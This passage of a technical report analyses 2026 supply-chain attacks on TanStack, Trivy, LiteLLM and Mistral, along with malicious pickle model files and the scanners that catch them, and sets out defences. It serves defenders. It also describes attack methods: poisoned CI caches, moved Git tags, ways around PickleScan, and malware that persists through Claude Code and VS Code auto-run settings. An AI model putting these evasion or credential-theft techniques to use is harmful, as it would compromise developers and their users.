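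The provenance record did not establish that the contents of each package came from the source code in that repository, though users might reasonably have inferred this. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* allows the build's own steps to supply the names and hashes of the files they produce, and at TanStack those steps were running the attacker's code. The provenance showed where the signing took place, but users had to trust that only the maintainers' code was running there.

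Several reports said that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, wrote this on the day of the attack, and the French technology site Clubic later repeated it. The signatures were valid, but SLSA (2026) disputes the level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the attack depended on three things that Level 3 forbids: one run altered a cache that another run used, the attacker's code persisted from the first run into the second, and the build steps could reach the signing identity. The SLSA project has an obvious interest in showing that its top level did not fail. But an earlier version of its specification already contained the same prohibitions, including one that named cache poisoning, so the project did not invent the distinction after the attack.

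According to SLSA, a Level 3 build platform would have blocked the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack, which seems right. But Level 3 only protects the build process. If a maintainer merges a malicious script, a Level 3 platform will still build it and issue valid provenance for it. The trigger that let the attacker's code run is also outside SLSA's scope. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of its own, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

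Some users check that a package comes from the expected repository and workflow, but this stricter check would not have helped much because these packages did. The SLSA project points out that both release jobs ended in failure, so an alert on packages published during a failed job would have caught the attack within minutes. Such an alert is worth having because it takes little effort to set up, but it would have worked here only because the malware broke the tests. TanStack counts the broken tests as one piece of luck and thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

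TanStack complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases. Once a maintainer has set it up, anything that runs in the workflow can publish. Eleven days after the attack, npm made a remedy, staged publishing, generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a staged version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. GitHub now recommends that projects allow their workflows only to stage releases, and *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers cannot approve a version until npm has scanned it for malware.

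With staging, all 84 versions would have waited for a person to approve them. That person would probably have noticed that two failed jobs had produced two versions of every package. In a less obvious attack, a maintainer who had just merged a fix would be expecting a release and might approve the malicious one without opening it. Approval is a much stronger safeguard if the maintainer first compares the staged package with a clean build.

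### OpenAI's certificates and Mistral's repositories

Installing an affected package started a program that searched the computer for cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens and other credentials. It sent them out through an encrypted messenger's network, so defenders had no attacker-run server to block. It then looked for other packages that the victim maintained and republished those with the same malware. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages. Researchers attribute the worm, which they call Mini Shai-Hulud, to TeamPCP, a group that had attacked a widely used security scanner in March.

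Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reports that the malware also added itself to the settings that make Claude Code and the editor VS Code run commands automatically. Uninstalling the package left these entries in place, so the malware started again the next time the developer opened the tool. A cleanup therefore has to cover these settings as well as the installed packages.

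At OpenAI the malware ran on two employees' devices. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which OpenAI published two days after the attack, reports unauthorised access to a limited group of internal repositories that those employees could use. The attackers copied out what OpenAI calls limited credential material and, by its account, no other code or information. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted releases. It found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials, reached customer data or altered its software. This is an early account from the affected company, but it is fairly specific about what went wrong.

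The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on macOS, Windows, iOS and Android. An attacker with the certificates' keys could have made a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI. The company does not say that anyone copied the keys, and it replaced the certificates as a precaution. It also worked with platform providers to stop new notarization under the old certificate. By default, macOS blocks new apps that Apple has not checked and notarized, even if their signatures are valid.

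The block on notarization let OpenAI delay revoking the certificate until 12 June. Immediate revocation could have made Macs refuse to open genuine copies of its apps before people had updated. The delay looks reasonable, although a user could still override the warning and open a fake. Keeping the certificates in source repositories is harder to defend, because malware on an ordinary employee's device could reach them there. A separate signing service can hold the keys and sign approved files without putting the keys on a developer's machine.

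After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source library, OpenAI had sped up work on several defences. It was tightening the protection of credentials in its CI/CD pipeline, adding software to check the provenance of new packages, and configuring package managers to refuse very new releases. The rollout was still under way in May, and the two devices did not yet have the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. A provenance check alone might well have let the package through, since its provenance was valid.

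The attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's software development kits, the packages that customers use to call its models, on both npm and PyPI. According to Clubic, the npm versions were available for 188 minutes, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May. The attackers also got into a system that Mistral uses to manage code. TeamPCP then offered to sell about 450 repositories, totalling about five gigabytes, for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* says that the group promised a single buyer exclusive possession and threatened to publish everything if no buyer appeared within a week.

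Mistral confirmed the intrusion but said the stolen material was not part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched. The file names in the sale listing refer to internal code for running and fine-tuning models, and to work for named customers. The names are weak evidence of what the files contain, so they don't show how much the loss matters. The archive is too small to include the weights of a large model.

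On 17 September somebody again advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*, who reports that the company denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, observes that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May. The seller could have been reselling old files, though the resemblance doesn't rule out a second break-in.

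Australian police had already arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that they face charges as alleged principal members of TeamPCP. Police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations. If the September listing was genuine, other people probably have copies of the code, and the arrests and new passwords can't recover them.

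### Refusing packages less than a day or a week old

The minimumReleaseAge setting, which OpenAI had not finished rolling out, makes a package manager ignore new versions until they reach a chosen age. It relies on other people finding the malware first, so its value depends on how long malicious versions usually stay available.

The malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages were live for 188 minutes. TanStack's maintainers began deprecating the affected packages at about 21:00 UTC, but deprecation only warns users and does not block installation. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that npm removed the files "later that evening". Even if that means shortly before midnight on the US west coast, the files were live for just under twelve hours. Waiting one day before installing new versions would have kept out the malicious ones in both cases, with at least twelve hours to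 spare. A seven-day wait would have left more room for slower discoveries.

Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes, and attackers can use that time to study the published fix and learn what the flaw was. Suppose a project's dependencies need 30 security fixes a year. A one-day wait adds 30 days of exposure to known flaws, counted across all the packages, and a seven-day wait adds 210. Many of those flaws will be in code that the project never runs, whereas credential-stealing malware can act as soon as someone installs it. Based on the evidence from May 2026, a one-day wait gives nearly all the benefit of a seven-day wait with a seventh of the added exposure.

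A team can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but someone should confirm that the fix is real, because an attacker can label a malicious release as urgent. A longer wait may suit build servers that hold signing keys, if their owners will review urgent fixes by hand. The wait also has to be set on every machine that installs packages, including laptops.

Even if everyone waited to install new packages, malware could still be discovered without victims, because automated scanners can examine a package as soon as it appears, on a machine with nothing worth stealing. StepSecurity says that its automated package analyser detected the TanStack attack. Malware written to do nothing for a month is a more serious problem, because a one-week waiting period will not keep it out unless somebody reads or tests the code closely enough to find it.

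npm has also made installation itself less dangerous. The TanStack malware ran during installation, through an extra dependency that npm fetched from GitHub and not from its own registry. In version 12, released in July 2026, npm stopped running dependencies' installation scripts and fetching dependencies from Git repositories unless the user allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. Either default would have blocked this route. Attackers can still put malware in a package's ordinary code, where it runs when a program uses the package.

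### Signing a model

The same reasoning applies to models, for which OpenSSF published a signing specification in 2025. The publisher hashes each file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed list. A match shows that nobody has changed the listed files since the publisher signed, so the check exposes a file swapped on a download site or in a company's own storage.

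A signature does not show that the model was sound when the publisher signed it. If an intruder had replaced a checkpoint a week earlier, the publisher would have unknowingly signed the resulting model. If an intruder's code ran in the signing job, as the malware ran in TanStack's release job, the intruder might get any file signed.

The storage paths from which training jobs load checkpoints have the same weakness as TanStack's cache key. To guard against a swapped file, each step can record the hash of what it wrote in a place that other jobs can't edit, and the next step can reject any file that doesn't match. To reach SLSA Level 3 for a training run, a lab would probably also have to declare every checkpoint and dataset as an input, identified by its hash.

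The training code should not have access to the signing key, which in practice means signing in a separate job on a separate machine. Before signing, that job can compare the model's hashes with those of the files the evaluators tested, so that it doesn't sign a checkpoint swapped in after the tests. A quantized copy has different hashes, so it needs its own tests and signature.

For ordinary packages, SLSA suggests that independent parties build the same source on their own machines and compare the results. This could have exposed the malware in TanStack's packages, because a clean build would not have contained it. Most labs can't repeat a training run exactly, so an outsider who receives a signed model usually has no equivalent way to find tampering that happened before signing.

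## A compromised security scanner: Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

Two months before the TanStack attack, hackers using the name TeamPCP got into AI companies' pipelines through Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in code, dependencies and container images. The hackers hid malware in Trivy, which probably stole the token that LiteLLM, a widely used piece of AI software, needed to publish its releases on PyPI. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared there. Mercor, a contractor that prepares training data for AI companies, reportedly lost data in the aftermath. The evidence is strong for the early steps of this attack and much weaker for the later ones.

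### How the attackers altered Trivy

In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions setup and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took a few days and the old ones did not all stop working at once. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, explains that an attacker with one valid token could have read the new secrets during the replacement.

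On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also altered two components that projects use to install and run Trivy in GitHub workflows. Workflows usually refer to these components by a tag, such as a version number, which anyone with enough rights can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the main component, so projects using those tags ran the attackers' code at their next build without having changed anything themselves. Each forged commit copied the author, date and message of the one it replaced, but a close look could reveal the forgery because commits dated 2021 now followed one from March 2026.

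The malware ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the output they expected. The altered tags on the main component stayed live for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers then published two malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-made containers.

The malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security says the label could be a false flag but finds the attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. The company also says the attack did not affect its commercial product, which shares no secrets or build machines with the open-source project and incorporates that project's code only after a delay and a review.

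### How a scan cost LiteLLM its publishing token

LiteLLM lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway, a shared server that holds the providers' keys. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* calls it a credential aggregator by design. Other AI tools, including the experiment tracker MLflow and the coding agent OpenHands, depend on it, so a team may have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it.

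*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes for the loss of the token. All the steps of LiteLLM's build shared one environment. The credentials for publishing releases were stored there as environment variables, which are named values that any program in the job can read. The scanning step fetched Trivy without specifying a version. When the altered Trivy ran, it could read the publishing credentials along with everything else in the environment.

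LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company "believes" that Trivy was the source of the compromise, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states it as fact. LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant to examine the build. Trivy probably was the source, but neither account includes the forensic record that would settle the question.

A scanner needs broad read access because it has to open the code, the dependencies and the finished container, and to find leaked passwords it must be able to read them. Teams want a scan on every build, so they add it to the pipeline, beside the secrets that the other steps use. Scanning doesn't require permission to publish, and LiteLLM's scan had that permission only because the publishing credentials were in the same pipeline. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of Endor Labs, who thinks TeamPCP picked such tools deliberately, because they run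 where valuable credentials are likely to be.

LiteLLM's team also had time to replace the stolen token, which would have stopped the attack. The last malicious Trivy images disappeared early on 23 March, and the first malicious LiteLLM version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Unless LiteLLM's build ran a leftover cached copy, the token stayed valid for at least 33 hours after it was stolen, and perhaps for almost five days. Aqua had published guidance for users on 20 March, but a team has to know that it ran the bad version before it can act on such a warning.

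The attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, so LiteLLM's public repository never contained the malware. Version 1.82.7 hid it in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), and also ran the malware whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.

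Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the malware after the package crashed inside his code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026). As at TanStack, the attackers' own bug helped expose them. They then tried to slow the response. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (Proulx, 2026) reports that they used a compromised GitHub account to close the public disclosure and made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

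### Forty minutes or five hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI counts 2 hours 32 minutes from their upload until it quarantined the package and stopped serving it. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine at about 13:38, roughly three hours after the upload. Much of the remaining difference comes from which event is counted as the end. Dholakia and Jaff say the packages had been deleted by 16:00, which is 5 hours 21 minutes after the upload.

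PyPI's figure is the best of these, since PyPI runs the registry. By its clock nobody had even reported the malware until 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Its download count also fits badly with 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, and the middle of that range gives:

17.5 million ÷ 10,080 minutes ≈ 1,740 installations a minute

1,740 × 40 minutes ≈ 69,000

1,740 × 152 minutes ≈ 264,000

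PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. If they were available for only 40 minutes, as LiteLLM says, every installation would have had to fetch one of them, at about 1.7 times the usual rate of installations. Over 152 minutes, the downloads would be 45% of normal traffic, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that they may be affected, which is more cautious than its 40-minute figure would suggest.

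Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because a build server that starts each build from a clean state may download the same package dozens of times a day. The counts of organisations come from other evidence. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, while another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

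About 2,500 is a fair estimate of the number of organisations whose data turned up, though one company can own several domains and a single archive may not contain everything the attackers took. The estimate doesn't show how many of these organisations suffered a further break-in.

### Where the chain would have broken

| Link | Evidence | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers keep their access to Trivy after 1 March | Confirmed | Revoking all the old credentials before creating new ones |
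| Other projects run the altered Trivy | Confirmed | Fixing the scanner by hash |
| LiteLLM's scan leaks its publishing token | Probable | Scanning without access to publishing secrets |
| Attackers publish malicious LiteLLM versions | Confirmed | A separate publishing job with no stored token |
| Users install them | Confirmed | Fixed dependencies, or a short wait before updating |
| Thieves take data from Mercor | Reported | The same precautions at Mercor, and keys that open little |
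| Outsiders use Mercor's data to find an Anthropic model | Alleged | Tighter control of contractors' accounts |

Pinning a dependency means fixing it to one exact copy, by either a version number or a hash of the contents. The malicious LiteLLM releases had new version numbers, so a project pinned to 1.82.6 never received them. LiteLLM's own container image had pinned dependencies and was not affected. The Trivy attackers moved existing version tags, so workflows that named an old version still got the malware, while those that named a commit by its hash generally did not.

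Pinning a component to a hash may not be enough, so anyone who does it also has to check what the component downloads. Some projects had pinned Trivy's main GitHub component to a commit from before 9 April 2025, and that older code fetched the Trivy installer by a movable tag. GitHub lists these projects as affected if they ran the component during the roughly four hours when the installer was malicious.

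A pinned scanner goes out of date and can miss new flaws. Teams can update its list of known flaws daily and the program itself less often, after a review. Waiting a day before installing a new version would have avoided all of these malicious releases, since each was removed within a day. But PyPI points out that two popular automated update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security updates by default.

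Isolating the scan would have helped even without pinning. The scanner can run on a fresh machine with a read-only copy of the code and no publishing credentials, and return only a report. It should also have little or no internet access, because malware could otherwise send out private source code. Isolation protects secrets but doesn't make the result trustworthy, because a compromised scanner can still report that bad code is clean.

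The job that has permission to publish can then do almost nothing else. With trusted publishing, LiteLLM would have had no long-lived PyPI token for the scan to leak. TanStack used trusted publishing and was still compromised, because the attacker's code ran inside the release job. Short-lived credentials and separate jobs work much better together than either alone.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

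LiteLLM adopted most of these remedies, but attackers breached it again on 21 October 2026. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes a pipeline that used trusted publishing, signed its container images and normally let only one account publish, from a specific office laptop. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the pipeline itself "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The company's investigation traced the attack to an unrevoked key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). In May somebody put the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public repository. The team flagged it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to reach that system and extract a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave access to every repository, and the attacker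 used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

Early in the week of the October attack, the team had relaxed its release rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The rule was only effective if the two accounts were controlled by different people. Approval from a physical device that malware can't copy would have been harder to fake, and the office laptop had provided roughly that protection.

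Checking the source repository might have helped users here, unlike at TanStack. The build records for the container image listed the repository as Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. Even so, the October version was downloaded about 49,000 times before PyPI quarantined it, according to the security firm Wiz.

### Training data in a contractor's hands

The reported loss at Mercor fits the way this malware worked. A malicious LiteLLM version could steal any keys on the machine where it was installed, and thieves could use those keys to open the company's storage. This route is plausible but unproven, since a contractor's keys can leak in many other ways. Meta reportedly paused its work with Mercor afterwards, which limits what the contractor can lose next but does not protect data already taken.

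Unauthorised users allegedly found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026 with the help of naming patterns learned from the Mercor breach, and reached it through a contractor's access. This is the least certain part of the account. If it is true, the naming patterns only helped these users find the model, and the contractor's access let them in. Less predictable names would have slowed them down a little, but contractor accounts that expire quickly, work only from approved devices and open only the systems needed for the job would have done more.

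Training data is worth stealing even without access to a model. The material that contractors prepare can include difficult questions, expert answers and grading instructions. A competitor can train on it directly and use it to learn what a lab is trying to teach its models and where they still fail. The lab can't reverse that loss the way it can replace a stolen password in minutes. A contractor may hold such material for several rival labs, so one break-in can expose them all. It also needs personal information about the experts it pays.

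Customers can set security terms when they hire a contractor. They can require it to store each customer's data separately, under different keys, so that one stolen key doesn't expose every customer's data, and to delete data soon after delivery, so that there is less to steal. They can also ask for pinned dependencies, isolated scans and the right to test both. A deadline of a day or two for reporting suspected breaches also matters, because customers won't know to revoke the contractor's access to their systems until they learn of the problem.

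A lab can also keep the data on its own systems and have the contractor's workers log in to label it. This makes bulk copying harder, though a worker can still photograph a screen. The lab also has to run the service and manage thousands of temporary accounts. If the data has to leave the lab's systems, the lab can remove internal project names and add a few harmless examples unique to each contractor's copy. If one of those examples turns up in a stolen archive, the lab knows whose copy leaked.

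## Model files that run code when loaded, and what testing finds in them

Model files downloaded from a public hub can carry malware, just as the software packages in the TanStack and LiteLLM attacks did, although they look more like data than programs. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, has long been the usual way to save a model, and a pickle file can run code chosen by its author as soon as someone loads it. Labs can scan such files without loading them, or load them on an isolated machine and watch what happens.

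### A file made of instructions

A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the loader as a small virtual machine that works through these steps in order and keeps intermediate values on a stack. Many steps just put a number, a piece of text or a list on the stack. One kind of step imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the stack. A benign model file uses these to call, for example, the PyTorch function that turns stored bytes back into an array of weights. A malicious file can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The loader calls whichever function the file names, so the commands run during loading, even if the victim never uses the model.

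People have warned in print since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code. Pickle stayed popular because it can store almost any Python object, so a researcher can save a half-finished experiment with one line of code. The risk exists inside labs as well as on public hubs. A training checkpoint often holds the optimizer's state and settings along with the weights. If a team saves its checkpoints as pickles, anyone who can write to the checkpoint storage can run code on the cluster that loads the next checkpoint.

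Safetensors, a format Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores only a header that describes the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. The file can't contain instructions for calling functions, so the loader has nothing to execute.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 model formats by whether they can carry code. Pickle and four related Python formats can, and four formats used with TensorFlow and Keras can in some circumstances. The researchers rated the other six safe, including safetensors and the format of the numerical library NumPy. The NumPy format is slightly less safe than that rating suggests, because a NumPy file can contain a pickle, although the pickle runs only if the loading program is set to allow it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face.

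Pickle is still widely used alongside safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model, and 21% had only pickle models. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file in the repository. People who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes share their training settings with it as a pickle file.

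### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The loader has an allow list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need, and it stops with an error if a file references any other function.

Kellas and colleagues tested the restricted loader on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. It blocked every malicious model but also refused 95 harmless ones. All 95 came from four of the 16 software libraries in the test, and those four handle language tagging, speech and image recognition. Most users would therefore never notice the restriction, but users of a few popular libraries would often run into it. In a wider sample, 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that the loader would refuse, and people downloaded those repositories almost 80 million times in a month.

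Some libraries deal with this by switching the protection off for their users. The language library flair does so in its loading function, and one model loaded this way has had over a million downloads. Users may not know the protection is off.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, writes a separate allow list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a model of that type should need. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's loader. Some of its refusals had mundane causes, such as image models that referred to the same function by two names. The researchers had to edit a few libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them, so it isn't yet fully automatic. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such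 attack.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier a malicious file could run code even with the restriction turned on. Ji'an Zhou discovered the flaw, and Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces Zhou's remark that PyTorch's documentation considered this mode safe. The flaw therefore exposed careful users who had turned on the restriction before it became the default. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt the loader's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.

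An allow list is much better than unrestricted loading, but it depends on the loader's own code being correct. A lab has little reason to rely on an allow list when a safetensors copy of the model exists. If there is no such copy, someone can convert the pickle on an isolated machine and bring only the numbers into the pipeline.

### Scanning files without running them

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses on uploaded models, lists the functions a file would import and checks them against a block list of dangerous ones. This method misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list, whereas an allow list would block every function not explicitly permitted, including safe ones left off by mistake.

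JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three ways to bypass PickleScan. The first was to give a plain pickle file a PyTorch extension. PickleScan read the file according to its extension and failed, while PyTorch used the contents and loaded it normally. The second was to damage a checksum in the archive that holds a PyTorch model. PickleScan stopped with an error, but PyTorch ignored the damage. The third was to import something from deep inside a forbidden package. PickleScan matched only exact names, so it rated the file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

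PickleScan's maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, about two months after JFrog reported them. A more general remedy for the first two is to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason, as JFrog advises. This would have stopped both tricks before anyone knew about them. Another evasion, in the function that reads PyTorch files, followed in 2026. Version 1.0.3 fixed it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026).

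JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, nevertheless defends block lists. It argues that strict allow lists slow people down until they bypass the lists, and flair is a fair example. But someone has to keep finding dangerous functions to add to a block list, and there are many. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for them systematically and found 133 that an attacker could misuse. Almost all of these got past the scanners they tested, and even the best scanner missed up to 89%. They also found 22 ways that common software ends up loading a pickle, 19 of which scanners missed. They reported the findings to the affected vendors before publishing.

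The results above come from attacks that researchers designed. Ali and Case also measured scanners on files that strangers had uploaded. They examined 145,000 models that appeared on Hugging Face and two other hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026, using their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its behavior. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The table shows these results alongside those for the older collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled.

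| Tool | Method | Caught, of 84 known malicious models | False alarms, of 252 harmless models | Caught, of 41 found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allow list | 84 | 95 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 | 41, by definition |

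ModelScan caught 89% of the older files and 29% of the newer ones. Earlier studies had already found 82 of the 84 older models on Hugging Face, so the makers of block lists may have had time to learn from them. The test used PickleScan 1.0.4, which came after the fixes above, so missing patches can't explain its 56% detection rate on the newer files. ModelAudit did best of the static tools on the newer files, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless collection.

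Fickling's numbers look absurd because it could not parse PyTorch's archives in this test. It did badly in a different way when *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested five tools on 3,000 malicious files designed to evade detection and 3,000 popular harmless ones. Fickling flagged every malicious file but also 2,834 of the harmless ones, which shows that a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged nothing in either group.

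### Loading a file and watching it

A dynamic test runs the suspect code on purpose, so using an isolated machine without credentials or private data is even more important than it was for LiteLLM's scan.

Watching a model for attacks is hard because loading even a harmless one can cause thousands of requests to the operating system. PyTorch reads configuration files, starts extra processes and looks up the type of processor. ModelShield wraps the functions that load and run models, labels each request with the operation that caused it, and carries the label over to any new process. It then looks for sequences of requests that amount to an attack. For example, it reports a theft if a model opens a file of login keys, then connects to an outside address and sends roughly as many bytes as it read, but opening the file alone doesn't raise an alarm.

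One of the 41 models was presented as a version of Qwen2 that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading the file opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the machine. The platform's scanners passed it for three days, during which it was downloaded 108 times. Simply comparing the file's size with what the model needed would have exposed it.

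A test has to run each model as well as load it. Of the 41 models, 22 misbehaved when ModelShield loaded them and 19 only when it ran them on an input. The tool therefore generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model. It can still miss malware that activates only on a particular input or date, and malware for another operating system, which won't work on the test machine.

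ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 models in the older collection, but 28 of the 37 it missed could not have done harm as supplied. Ali and Case found that 23 of these ran but did nothing harmful, mostly just printing text. Four had bugs or lacked a file they needed, and one contained no attack. Of the 56 models that could have done harm, ModelShield caught 47 at first and five more after the researchers installed missing software. The remaining four needed Windows.

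A hub might reasonably want to remove files that only print text, since the printed text proves that a stranger's code ran. A static scanner is the better tool for that. ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 newer files doesn't measure its detection rate, because those are the files it found. The researchers checked the detection rate by running the four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Manual review confirmed eight malicious models among the scanners' alarms, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

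### Ninety-five real alarms among ten thousand

Malicious models are rare on public hubs, and this makes even a good scanner hard to use. Suppose a hub holds 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the scanner's alarms are real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless files.

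The assumed share of malicious files is realistic. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 130 per million. Ali and Case found 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models, or about 390 per million, though they describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

Their check of 10,000 models shows the same problem in practice. The four static scanners together flagged 565 models, of which eight were confirmed as malicious and 557 were false alarms, so reviewers had to look at about 70 files for each malicious one. Flagging a model when any of the four scanners raises an alarm catches more malware, but it also accumulates the false alarms from all four.

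Small tests can miss false alarms. ModelShield raised none on 252 harmless models, but a tool that wrongly flags 1% of files would have about an 8% chance of the same result. An earlier dynamic tool, ModelTracer, also raised none on those 252 models or on the 3,000 that Pradhan and colleagues used. Yet according to Ali and Case, 84% of the models that ModelTracer's developers flagged in their own study of Hugging Face were false positives. Popular, well-behaved models are less likely to trigger false alarms than the full range of models people upload to a hub.

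A hub can run a static scanner first, then run ModelShield on only the flagged files. ModelShield handles about 4,850 models a day on one machine, so it would need around 206 days for a million files but only about two for the 10,000 or so that the scanner had flagged. However, ModelShield would not test the five malicious files that the scanner missed, and it may clear some that the scanner caught. A lab that imports 300 outside models a year would expect three false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 1%, few enough for an engineer to check by hand.

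### Pickle inside model servers

Pickle can also be dangerous where no model file is involved. An inference server is the software that runs a finished model and answers requests, often across several machines that exchange messages. Oligo Security found that several of these servers used a function from the messaging library ZeroMQ that receives a message and unpickles it. The servers used it on network connections that required no password or key, so anyone who could reach such a connection could send a pickle and run code on the server.

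Oligo first saw this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in other projects, which it traced to developers copying from one another, sometimes line for line. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that cannot call functions, in October 2024. In May 2025 vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM began checking an authentication code on messages. Modular's Max Server moved to a safer message format in June. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the Python library that supplies the function has also addressed the issue.

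Removing pickle is a stronger fix than adding authentication. Authentication keeps strangers out, but anyone who steals the key can still run code if the server unpickles messages. This is a particular problem on a model server, which has to hold the weights in readable form while it runs.

Static testing of the source code would probably have caught this. The dangerous function has a distinctive name, so a rule that flags each use of it would have pointed reviewers to the right line, here and in every project that copied the code. The rule would also flag some calls that handle only messages that never leave one machine. A more selective rule would trace data through the program and report only calls that receive data from the network. A team needs to know that unpickling is dangerous before it writes either rule, and Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about this function.

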